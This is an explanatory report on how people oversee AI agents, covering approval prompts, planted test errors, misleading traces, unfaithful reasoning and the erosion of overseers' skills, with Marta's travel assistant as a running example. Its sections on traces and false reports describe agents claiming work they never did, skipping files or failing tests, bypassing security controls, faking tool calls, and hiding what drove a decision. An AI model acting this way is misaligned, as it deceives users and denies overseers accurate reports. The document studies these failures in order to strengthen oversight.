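But the gap between how often people reject plans and how often they reject single steps could be just as wide if they paid the same attention to both, because a plan contains many steps. Suppose a user has a 3% chance of objecting to any single step and rejects a plan if they object to even one. If the objections are independent, the chance of rejecting a 16-step plan is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%.

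Rejecting a plan also differs from rejecting an action. A user who turns down a plan is often asking for a revision, which disrupts little because no work has started, whereas refusing an action halfway through a task risks stalling it. Refusal can also seem pointless because, as Salerno and colleagues note, agents are designed to look for another route after a user denies a request. And once the user has sent back the bad plans, fewer of the actions that follow should deserve rejection.

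The 39% measures how often people want changes to plans. Anthropic has not published how often people catch dangerous steps hidden in plans, so this evidence doesn't show that plan review is a poor safeguard. An experiment like the one with the 1,053 testers could measure that catch rate by putting the dangerous command in a plan instead of a prompt.

### Fewer prompts and larger batches

If repetition dulls attention, one remedy is to ask people for approval less often. Filtering out harmless requests would also make harmful ones less rare among those that remain, so people should be less likely to miss them.

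The testers' results suggest that the gain from showing fewer prompts would be modest. Suppose a tired user catches 5% of the 10 harmful actions in the earlier example, so 9.5 get through. A filter then removes most of the harmless prompts, along with 2 of the harmful ones, and the user's catch rate recovers to 17%. The user now stops 1.4 of the 8 harmful actions that still produce a prompt, and 8.6 of the 10 get through. Fewer prompts are still better, because the filter would have to hide about 7 of the 10 harmful actions before the user did worse than with all the prompts. But the user would not become a reliable reviewer unless the extra time and the higher share of real threats raised the catch rate well above 17%.

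Mitchell and colleagues propose batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows the user all of the changes together, so the user can judge whether they make sense as a whole. Marta would probably notice the clash with her dentist appointment if the flight and the week's calendar appeared on one screen. Batch review works well for edits that the user can discard. But the user has to review a payment or an email before it takes effect, when the batch is still a plan and lacks detail. Mitchell and colleagues warn that experienced developers sometimes treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and that habit would leave later departures from the plan unchecked.

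The host could also hold a payment for ten seconds after Marta clicks "Yes" and let her cancel it, similar to the correction key in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment. Given only a second chance, their volunteers corrected many of their own misses, although they were telling hammers from fruit, not reviewing payments. A delay will not help a user who never understood the command. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should also make clear whether an action is recoverable, which would at least help people see when to slow down.

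### Planted test errors

Giving reviewers something to find is another way to keep them alert. Many countries require airport scanners to occasionally insert fictitious weapons into images of real luggage and tell the screener afterwards. Authorities use this mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the 250 real trials contained a T. In one of two rounds, the researchers added 50 extra trials and showed the students the right answer after each. For about half of the students, the extra trials were scattered among the real ones and all contained a T. For the others, the extra trials came in a single block and only half contained a T. Both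 groups found more of the Ts in the real trials when the round included extra trials, and false alarms stayed rare.

The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students had to look for both T and O, they improved more on whichever letter appeared more often in the planted trials. Similarly, planted deletion commands might help an assistant's user notice deletions but do little to help them notice an unusual payment or an email to the wrong person. Attackers may also use methods that don't resemble the planted examples.

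*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to stop people missing targets that seldom appear, including having people search in pairs and making them respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases among the scans worked no better than having two people read each scan.

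Planted errors can also be used to measure the catch rate, and this use doesn't depend on any of the above. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an employer could give someone who misses a test error a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could turn the scores into performance targets. A private user like Marta has no employer to run the tests, so her supplier would have to send her fake requests, which she might reasonably resent.

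### Training, responsibility and committing first

Skitka ran a second simulation with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Telling them that they must verify the aid's instructions, displaying the word "Verify" next to each instruction, and adding a second person to watch the instruments all made no significant difference to how many wrong instructions they followed. The small print under chatbots that asks users to double-check important information may therefore do little to prevent similar errors.

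Explaining the bias itself did help students reject wrong instructions. Those who learned what kinds of error people make with automated aids, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 of the six, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. The explanation did not help students notice events that the aid failed to announce.

A more demanding approach makes people record their own judgement before they see the machine's answer, so that the answer cannot become their starting point. Buçinca and colleagues studied "cognitive forcing", a family of designs that push people to think before they accept a suggestion, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend using it for agents. Before the assistant searched for flights, Marta would enter the most she was willing to pay and the hours she was free. The €412 fare and the evening of the 13th would then appear next to her own answers, where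 a mismatch would be hard to overlook.

This works for decisions the user already has an opinion about. Marta knows her budget, but she can't say in advance which shell command should come next. Doing this also takes effort every time, and people use assistants mainly to save effort.

Users tend to dislike the designs that help them most. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people may prefer systems that leave them more reliant, and argue that user satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether oversight works. A supplier that follows satisfaction scores would remove the friction these designs add. If the supplier keeps it, users may switch to bypass mode to avoid it.

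## What users can find out about an agent's decisions

Even users who have the time and the will to check an assistant's work get most of their information about it from the assistant. They can read the plan it proposes, the trace of what it does and the summary it writes at the end, and they can ask it to explain any step. The host may record tool calls and their results automatically, but the model writes nearly everything else, including the commentary that makes the trace readable.

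### Failures that users report

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) draws on 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. It lists 23 ways an agent can fail the person who delegated a task to it, sorted into seven groups. A language model searched the posts and found 6,623 of these failures in 4,367 posts.

| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
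|---|---|---|
| Time and resources | 29.0% | Running on without making progress |
| Instructions and plans | 26.8% | Departing from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting an action that never happened |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Taking a consequential step without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Giving a wrong answer with great confidence |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Disclosing customers' names |
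| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Skipping failing tests instead of fixing the code |

The shares reflect what people chose to post, often about coding, so they don't show how common each failure is. The researchers also asked 73 experienced users to read short scenarios and each rate five types of failure for how serious they were and how easy they would be to notice.

People tended to expect the types they rated more severe to be harder to notice. Across the 23 types, the rank correlation between severity and noticeability was −0.61, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. Bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without asking, and reporting actions that never happened all scored high on severity and low on noticeability.

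These ratings are opinions about scenarios, and nobody measured whether the raters would have missed the failures. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the pattern. But users can only report failures they noticed. Five of 17 raters reported an agent bypassing a security control, and one of 14 reported an agent exposing information. Those numbers could be low because the failures are rare or because they usually go unnoticed.

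Users' memories are also an unreliable record of an assistant's failures. When asked to recall a failure unprompted, none of the 73 participants mentioned excessive flattery or apology, but 13 of 16 raters recognised it from their own experience after reading a scenario about it.

### What a trace can hide

Experiments give a better idea of what people notice. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a browser agent from Microsoft Research. The agent displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

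In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate instead. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed that, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

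Another participant ordered a pizza and some side dishes. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser on the same screen showed only two items in the cart.

Participants found the traces long and repetitive. Shortening a trace makes it easier to read, but may leave out the step that went wrong. The second study compared three kinds of summary with 12 people, eight of whom had also taken part in the first. Participants saw a finished task and had to decide whether the answer was correct. They identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written justification linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The checklist also took the longest to use. Each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, which may account for some of the gap.

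People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. This mistake is easy to make because an agent can follow sensible steps and carry one of them out badly. If an assistant searches a user's mail, reads her calendar, compares fares and books a flight, a flowchart of those steps looks the same whether or not the assistant took account of a dentist's appointment on the calendar.

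For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and tested this display on 12 new people. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new display for four and the original for four. When people correctly spotted an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the original. But accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display and 3.6 with the original.

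All of these effects are uncertain because the study had so few participants. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved on spotting errors includes zero, and the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes it. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which Marta would be unlikely to do every day. This may have reduced the difference between the two displays.

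The extra confidence may have come from the checklist's green ticks. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a tick. People may find a false statement more convincing when it is displayed more clearly.

### Checks that cannot reveal the error

A user can also test the assistant's work instead of reading about it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent error that passed the task's automatic checks. The researchers told participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

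Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants looked for problems beyond the required checks, but often what they did could not have exposed the error. In one task, the code was supposed to total a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. In 35 attempts, participants' targeted checks produced evidence that could have revealed the error, but in five of those they did not realise what the evidence meant.

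After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had worked. In the second round, they fixed 51% of silent errors, up from 28% in the first, and targeted their checks better. Their confidence hardly changed. The improvement is encouraging, but Marta would rarely get such feedback.

The study also included errors that made the automatic checks fail visibly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when they completed one correct task in between. A single success may have undone the alertness that the failure produced.

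That result is fragile, though. The 11 attempts came from only six people, and task difficulty varied widely. Participants fixed 8% of the silent errors in one task and 75% in another. Overall, they fixed about the same share of silent errors that came before a visible failure (39%) as of those that came after one (40%). Dissanayake's team calls the evidence for short-lived alertness suggestive.

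### Reports of work that was never done

If a user asks an agent whether a job is finished, the answer may be wrong. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave agents their own email accounts and spent two weeks trying to make them fail. One researcher asked an agent called Ash to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it eventually reset the email program on its own machine and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner then checked the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there.

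Agents sometimes tell users that a task succeeded when it failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 test runs in which agents handled simulated customer service requests. Agents claimed success in 616 (36%) of the 1,730 runs that failed, or about 6% of all runs. For example, an agent might tell a customer that a $686 refund had gone through when the database contained no such refund.

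Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but only 3% of failed telecom runs. In the telecom tests, the simulated customer could also check whether a fix had worked. This suggests that a check by the user may reduce false claims of success, but doesn't prove it, because the telecom tasks differed in other ways too.

False reports were much more common in a set of long review tasks. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, to review collections of files, for example in a security audit of a billing service. All the files would have fitted in each model's context window, but in 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file completely unread.

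In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The researchers had hidden defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had read at least part of every file. In a separate experiment with six models, agents covered more files when they were required to delegate work to other agents, but when a review was still incomplete, the report usually hid the gap.

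Smyth's team made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so these rates don't apply to everyday requests. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) found far fewer problems in ordinary software work. They compared 23,247 code changes by five agents with the agents' descriptions of them, and classed 1.7% of the descriptions as badly mismatched. Their automatic method missed nearly half of the mismatches in a sample they checked by hand, so the true figure may be higher. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally match their edits.

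The type of work may explain part of the difference. Anyone can compare a description of a code change with the code itself, and human reviewers accepted only 28% of the badly described changes, compared with 80% of the others. A file review leaves no such product to check, so if an agent skips nine of forty files, its report can look the same as a complete one, and only the record of its tool calls would show the gap.

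Training may also encourage false reports. If the people or programs that grade a model's work during training see only its summary, they may reward a convincing one over one that honestly admits the job is incomplete. Smyth and colleagues consider this a possible cause but did not test it. OpenAI has blamed similar grading for false claims by o3, an earlier model.

### Why an explanation may not match the decision

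Suppose Marta asks why the assistant chose the flight on the evening of the 13th, and it answers that she would arrive rested for the conference. The model generates this answer the same way it generates any other text, so the answer may not describe the computation that selected the flight.

The reasoning that a model writes before it acts can leave out what influenced its decision. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and they call it faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. They can test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the hint makes the model switch to B but its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning is not faithful. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that models trained to reason at length acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of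 the time. Similarly, Marta's assistant might choose a flight because a travel site labelled it "recommended", but give the arrival time as its reason.

Reasoning can also mislead a reader about which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of individual steps in solutions to maths problems. They cut a solution off just before a step, had the model finish it 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they did the same with the step included. The step's importance is

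P(same answer with the step) − P(same answer without it)

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error and should check. The first check had no effect on the probability, but the second raised it from about 52% to 94%, an importance of 0.42. The two checks read almost alike, so someone reading the solution could not have known that only one of them mattered. Other AI models that tried to pick out the important steps did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. These were small models solving maths problems, so the findings apply to assistants only by analogy.

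An agent's written reasoning is sometimes made up. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes how Anthropic traced the internal computation of an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the model had written a plausible argument for an answer already in its prompt, but the argument didn't match the computation that produced its answer.

Still, stated reasoning is often informative. Du and colleagues cite evidence that it tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem, as with a calculation too long to do in one step. Models trained to reason also state their reasoning more faithfully than others. So Marta may learn more from a trace about a difficult piece of planning than about a quick choice between two flights. However, *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research in which models' reasoning appeared faithful but left out key factors. Marta could find nothing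 false in such an explanation and still not know why the assistant acted.

A trace can include evidence that made no difference to the action. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports that agents sometimes went ahead with an action even when researchers withheld information needed to justify it. If Marta's assistant would have booked the flight without opening her calendar, then opening it does not explain the booking. The trace shows her evidence that could support the decision, but not whether the decision depended on it.

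### What better tools could solve

Assistants are new, and their displays will probably improve. Software can already catch many false reports by comparing them with the record of tool calls, as Smyth and colleagues did. A host could show Marta the assistant's claim to have read all 40 files next to a count showing that it had opened only 31. The host would not need to work out why the claim was false.

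Asking another AI model to read the conversation and judge whether the job was done is less reliable. In Advani's customer service tests, the best AI judge would have told a false claim of success from a true one at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages, as a person might. A simple program based on word patterns reached 83%, but it needed training examples with known outcomes.

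The records also need protection from the agent. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, into the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI agents. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of fake tool calls, so even investigators cannot always trust an agent's record.

Better traces could also save users effort. Mittal and colleagues suggest a trial run before consequential tasks, a display that groups actions by goal instead of listing them in order, and screenshots at the end as evidence of what happened. Participants in the browser studies wanted to see what the agent had searched for but not found, and which other options it could have chosen. A line such as "I assumed you were free on the evening of the 13th" would help Marta. But judging by the third browser study, people may like a display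 and work faster with it without catching many more errors.

Explaining decisions is harder. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) identifies a pattern of activity inside models that influences whether they call a tool at all, and the pattern holds across different tools and subjects. This is progress, but the pattern cannot explain why the assistant chose this flight, which is what Marta wants to know.

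Another approach is to test explanations by experiment. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes changing the factor a model named as decisive and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. A host could change the arrival times in a copy of the search results and run the choice again. If the assistant still picked the same flight, arrival time was probably not the main reason. The paper also suggests using such tests to train models to explain themselves more faithfully.

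Even tools that reveal something true may not help the person or program using them. *AuditBench* (2026) gave AI investigators tools for finding hidden behaviours in other models. Some investigators hardly used a helpful tool, while others relied on one so heavily that they missed things they would otherwise have found.

### Checking an outcome without understanding the decision

For many tasks, Marta can check what the assistant did without knowing why it did it. She can look up the date on the airline's website, the amount in her bank account and the clash in her calendar. Ash's owner also discovered the undeleted email by looking in the mailbox instead of asking the agent. These checks work even if every explanation the assistant gives is wrong.

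Reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards is too late to stop a payment, and it doesn't show users what the agent failed to consider, such as a cheaper flight on a site it never opened. One participant in the browser studies said they could check particular facts but not whether the agent's search was complete.

Users also learn little about an agent's next decision from one good outcome. If the flight suits Marta, the assistant may have read her calendar correctly or been lucky. Before she lets it book all her travel without asking, she needs either to know what its decisions depend on or to test it on many trips, including some with difficult scheduling conflicts.

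Checking outcomes also takes skill. In the programming study, the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent errors they faced, while the six beginners fixed 17%. These groups are tiny, but across all 36 participants, people with more Python skill did better, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

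## How reliance erodes the skill to check and take over

Checking an assistant's work takes skill, and people may lose that skill by letting the assistant do the work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants where engineers had handed routine control to computers and left human operators to watch the system and step in when it failed. The operators now faced only the rare, difficult situations, without the daily practice that had prepared them for these.

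### From less practice to a poor takeover

Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only been watching the process may handle the controls like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction.

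Operators also forget how the process behaves, because people recall best what they use often, and they lose track of what it is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. They also need more skill than on a normal day, because something unusual has usually gone wrong.

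Suppose Marta has let her assistant arrange all her travel for a year. Her flight home is cancelled while the assistant is down. She no longer remembers what her employer's travel policy allows, and she doesn't know whether the assistant has already asked the airline for a refund, so rebooking takes her an hour instead of the ten minutes it used to take.

Monitoring a working system is difficult too. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the computer is doing the job well. The computer can weigh more factors, and weigh them faster, than a person can follow, so the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until that is no longer possible, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

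Bainbridge reasoned from research on plant operators and attention, and did not measure how quickly skills fade. The comparison with AI assistants is also limited, because some plant failures leave only seconds to respond, while Marta can often pause her assistant and catch up.

### Experts who used AI in colonoscopies

People who have worked with AI may do worse without it because they have lost a skill, never learned it, or are trying less hard. Strictly speaking, only losing a skill is deskilling. The distinction matters because someone who is trying less hard may need better incentives rather than retraining.

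The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI to spot bowel growths in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the AI was introduced, they had it on some days but not others. In the three months before its introduction, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed it.

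Other things changed at the same time, though. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could explain the drop. He also doubted that doctors with some 27 years of experience would lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

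Another result in the study supports this caution. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it, although the difference could be due to chance. AI usually raises detection, so a change in patients or workload may have lowered the rate in all examinations.

A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. The difference between before and after was not statistically significant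 for either group.

The experienced doctors may still have lost some skill, because the confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The AI also did not measurably change their detection rate while they had it, so they may never have relied on it.

The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish drop looks more like reduced attention than lost ability. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the Polish result as a "signal", its term for a finding that rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations. It does not count the Norwegian trial among the nine main studies it appraises.

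### Programmers who never learned the skill

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested learning in a randomised trial. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had access to a chatbot that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill someone checking an agent's code needs most. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, wrote of the trial that people will still need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes settings.

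Participants in this trial had never used Trio before, so they missed a chance to gain a skill rather than losing one they had. The gap appeared at every level of coding experience, so even experienced programmers may fail to learn a new tool when they let an assistant do the work with it.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the AI. Four participants who had it write all their code averaged 39%. Two others also had it write their code, but then asked questions until they understood the result, and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the second pair may have been keener to learn. The quiz came straight after the tasks, and nobody tested whether the gap lasted. Shen and Tamkin expect a bigger loss with agents, which don't require users to think about what to ask at each step.

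### People who stop trying

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They gave 1,372 people reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the classic problem of this kind, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

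In the first experiment, people without AI solved 45.8% of the problems. Others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to give the tempting wrong answer about half the time. These people solved 71.0% of the problems when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. When they asked it and got a wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time. They were more confident in their answers than people who worked alone.

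A later experiment tested how much of this was due to lack of effort. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while participants without pay or feedback rejected 20.0%. Many people who accept a wrong answer could therefore have rejected it. But the researchers introduced pay and feedback together, and the feedback revealed that the chatbot was unreliable, so some of the improvement may reflect wariness rather than effort.

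In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers. Even with pay and feedback, participants accepted more than half of the wrong answers they received.

Shaw and Nave also propose that AI is a third system of thought alongside intuition and deliberation, an idea that Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents as important for managers. The results don't depend on that theory. They don't show that using AI weakens people's reasoning over time, because each participant took part only once.

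### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user who approves an agent's steps instead of carrying them out has fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives or doubt a result. The user grows distant from the work and starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. As the agent improves, the user has to intervene less often and is less prepared to do so.

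The colonoscopy, coding and reasoning studies support only part of this. They measured people who had help with a task, not people who spent months approving an agent's actions. Someone who reads an agent's work closely might learn from it, as the two programmers who questioned the chatbot seem to have done. The evidence that delegating work can weaken people's skills is therefore stronger than the evidence that overseeing it does.

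Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make agents themselves harder to oversee. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and often evaluate agents by what users accept. Suppose Marta's assistant proposes a flight that clashes with her dentist appointment, and its description can either mention the clash or leave it out. When she is alert, she checks her calendar and rejects the flight either way, but when she is tired, she rejects it only if the description mentions the clash. If her approvals count as success in training, the model learns to leave the clash out. Future plans then become easier to approve, which gives her even less reason to look closely.

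This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer rewards approval and assumes that approval means the work is good. Mitchell and colleagues add that a model might learn which failures users tend to notice and avoid only those.

The evidence for the separate links varies widely.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People who delegate a new task learn less | Shen and Tamkin | Measured over about an hour |
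| Experts lose skills they already had | Budzyń and colleagues; Pedersen and colleagues | Results conflict |
| People approve more after many reviews | Studies of GitHub reviewers and paid testers | Measured, but the cause is uncertain |
| Users prefer AI that agrees with them | Research that Mitchell and colleagues cite | Measured for chatbots |
| Careless approvals shape how agents are trained | Common training methods make it possible | Conjecture |
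| That training makes harmful actions easier to approve | None for the loop as a whole | Conjecture |

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential". They suggest looking for it by tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident and easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue. Developers could weaken the loop by comparing users' approvals with independent checks of the work before training on those approvals. The loop would matter less if developers relied mainly on feedback from other AI models, although those models could have their own blind spots.

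### Organisations with nobody left to take over

In an organisation, loss of skill combines with loss of staff. Suppose a company's ten clerks process 400 expense claims a day, 40 each. The company gives the work to an assistant and keeps three clerks to check it. When the assistant goes down, the three can process 120 claims a day if they are as fast as before, which leaves 280 undone. If lack of practice has halved their speed, they process 60 and leave 340. Retraining would help, but in this example most of the backlog comes from having seven fewer clerks.

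Those seven also took knowledge with them, such as which suppliers send duplicate invoices and which manager must approve an exception. The remaining clerks may know these things because they once did the work by hand, but their successors will not. Bainbridge made the same point about automated plants in 1983, where the operators monitoring the systems relied on skills they had learned from manual control, which later generations could not be expected to have.

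The coding trial suggests how this could happen in software companies. Less experienced workers tend to gain the most speed from AI, but they also have the most to learn. A company that gives all its beginners' work to agents may not notice the problem until its senior engineers retire and nobody is left who can review the agents' code. Mitchell and colleagues warn of organisations where no one left understands the work well enough to oversee it.

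A manual fallback also needs information that remains available after the failure. Bainbridge worried that operators used to computer displays might lose them in an emergency, and discussed wiring the most important readings directly to the control panel. Similarly, Marta's employer could keep a list of current bookings, pending payments and supplier contacts that staff can open without the assistant. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, returned to Bainbridge's ironies because society had become so dependent on complex technology.

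The case for these organisational risks is based more on reasoning than on measurement. The medical and coding studies tested individuals, and none examined whether an organisation could keep working through an outage.

### Adaptation, dispensable skills and AI as a teacher

People may learn over time when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as a plan unfolds. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Their reply is only partly convincing, because the Norwegian doctors did not measurably lose skill, and Shaw and Nave's participants became much more discerning when told after every answer whether they were right. But everyday users rarely get such feedback, so they may adapt slowly, if at all.

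Some skills can lapse without much harm. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because anyone can look up the exact form of a command, and they expect this knowledge to matter less as AI tools spread. Someone who supervises an agent has more need to understand what code does and why it fails. Marta could forget how to search for fares without much risk, as long as she can still tell whether a booking suits her calendar and budget.

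Whether the overseer needs the skill to take over depends on how easily the task can stop. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where that is simple and cheap. An assistant sorting old photographs can stop halfway, and nobody has to finish the job by hand that day. But if a payroll run fails on the last day of the month, someone has to keep it going, as with an aircraft in flight.

Better results with AI could be worth some loss of skill without it. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, asked whether the loss matters if doctors and AI together find more cancer. He countered that an unsupervised AI could make its own mistakes on a massive scale. The Polish figures seem to weaken the case for accepting the loss, since detection with AI was no higher than before its introduction.

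AI can also teach. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better in colonoscopies, but this was a retrospective study of only six doctors. But Shen and Tamkin cite research in which consultants without technical training did better data analysis with AI, then lost the advantage without it. The researchers compared the AI to an "exoskeleton". Learners probably have to engage with the explanation to keep the skill, and an agent that returns a finished result makes the explanation easy to skip.

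### Practising without the assistant

Bainbridge proposed giving operators hands-on control for a short period in every shift, or time on a simulator where that was impractical. Simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge advised training people in general problem-solving strategies rather than fixed responses. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

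Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar measures for agents but don't test them. Employees would regularly do their underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of the same work. Shared shifts and enforced breaks would limit fatigue.

The Polish centres' schedule was accidentally close to a test of rotation, because the same doctors had AI on some days and not on others. Detection on the days without AI still fell. If the AI caused the fall, alternating days was not enough to protect them. The Norwegian doctors worked without AI for a longer stretch and showed no clear loss, but they may not have relied on it much before. Neither study assigned doctors to different practice schedules, so employers can't learn from them how much unassisted work people need. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work both with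 and without AI, in a random order.

Unassisted practice can harm other people. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, if doctors did 100 colonoscopies without AI to keep their skills, about eight more patients would leave with an undetected adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that AI's true benefit is smaller, because doctors in the comparison groups may have become worse at working without it. Practising on simulators or old recordings would avoid the problem.

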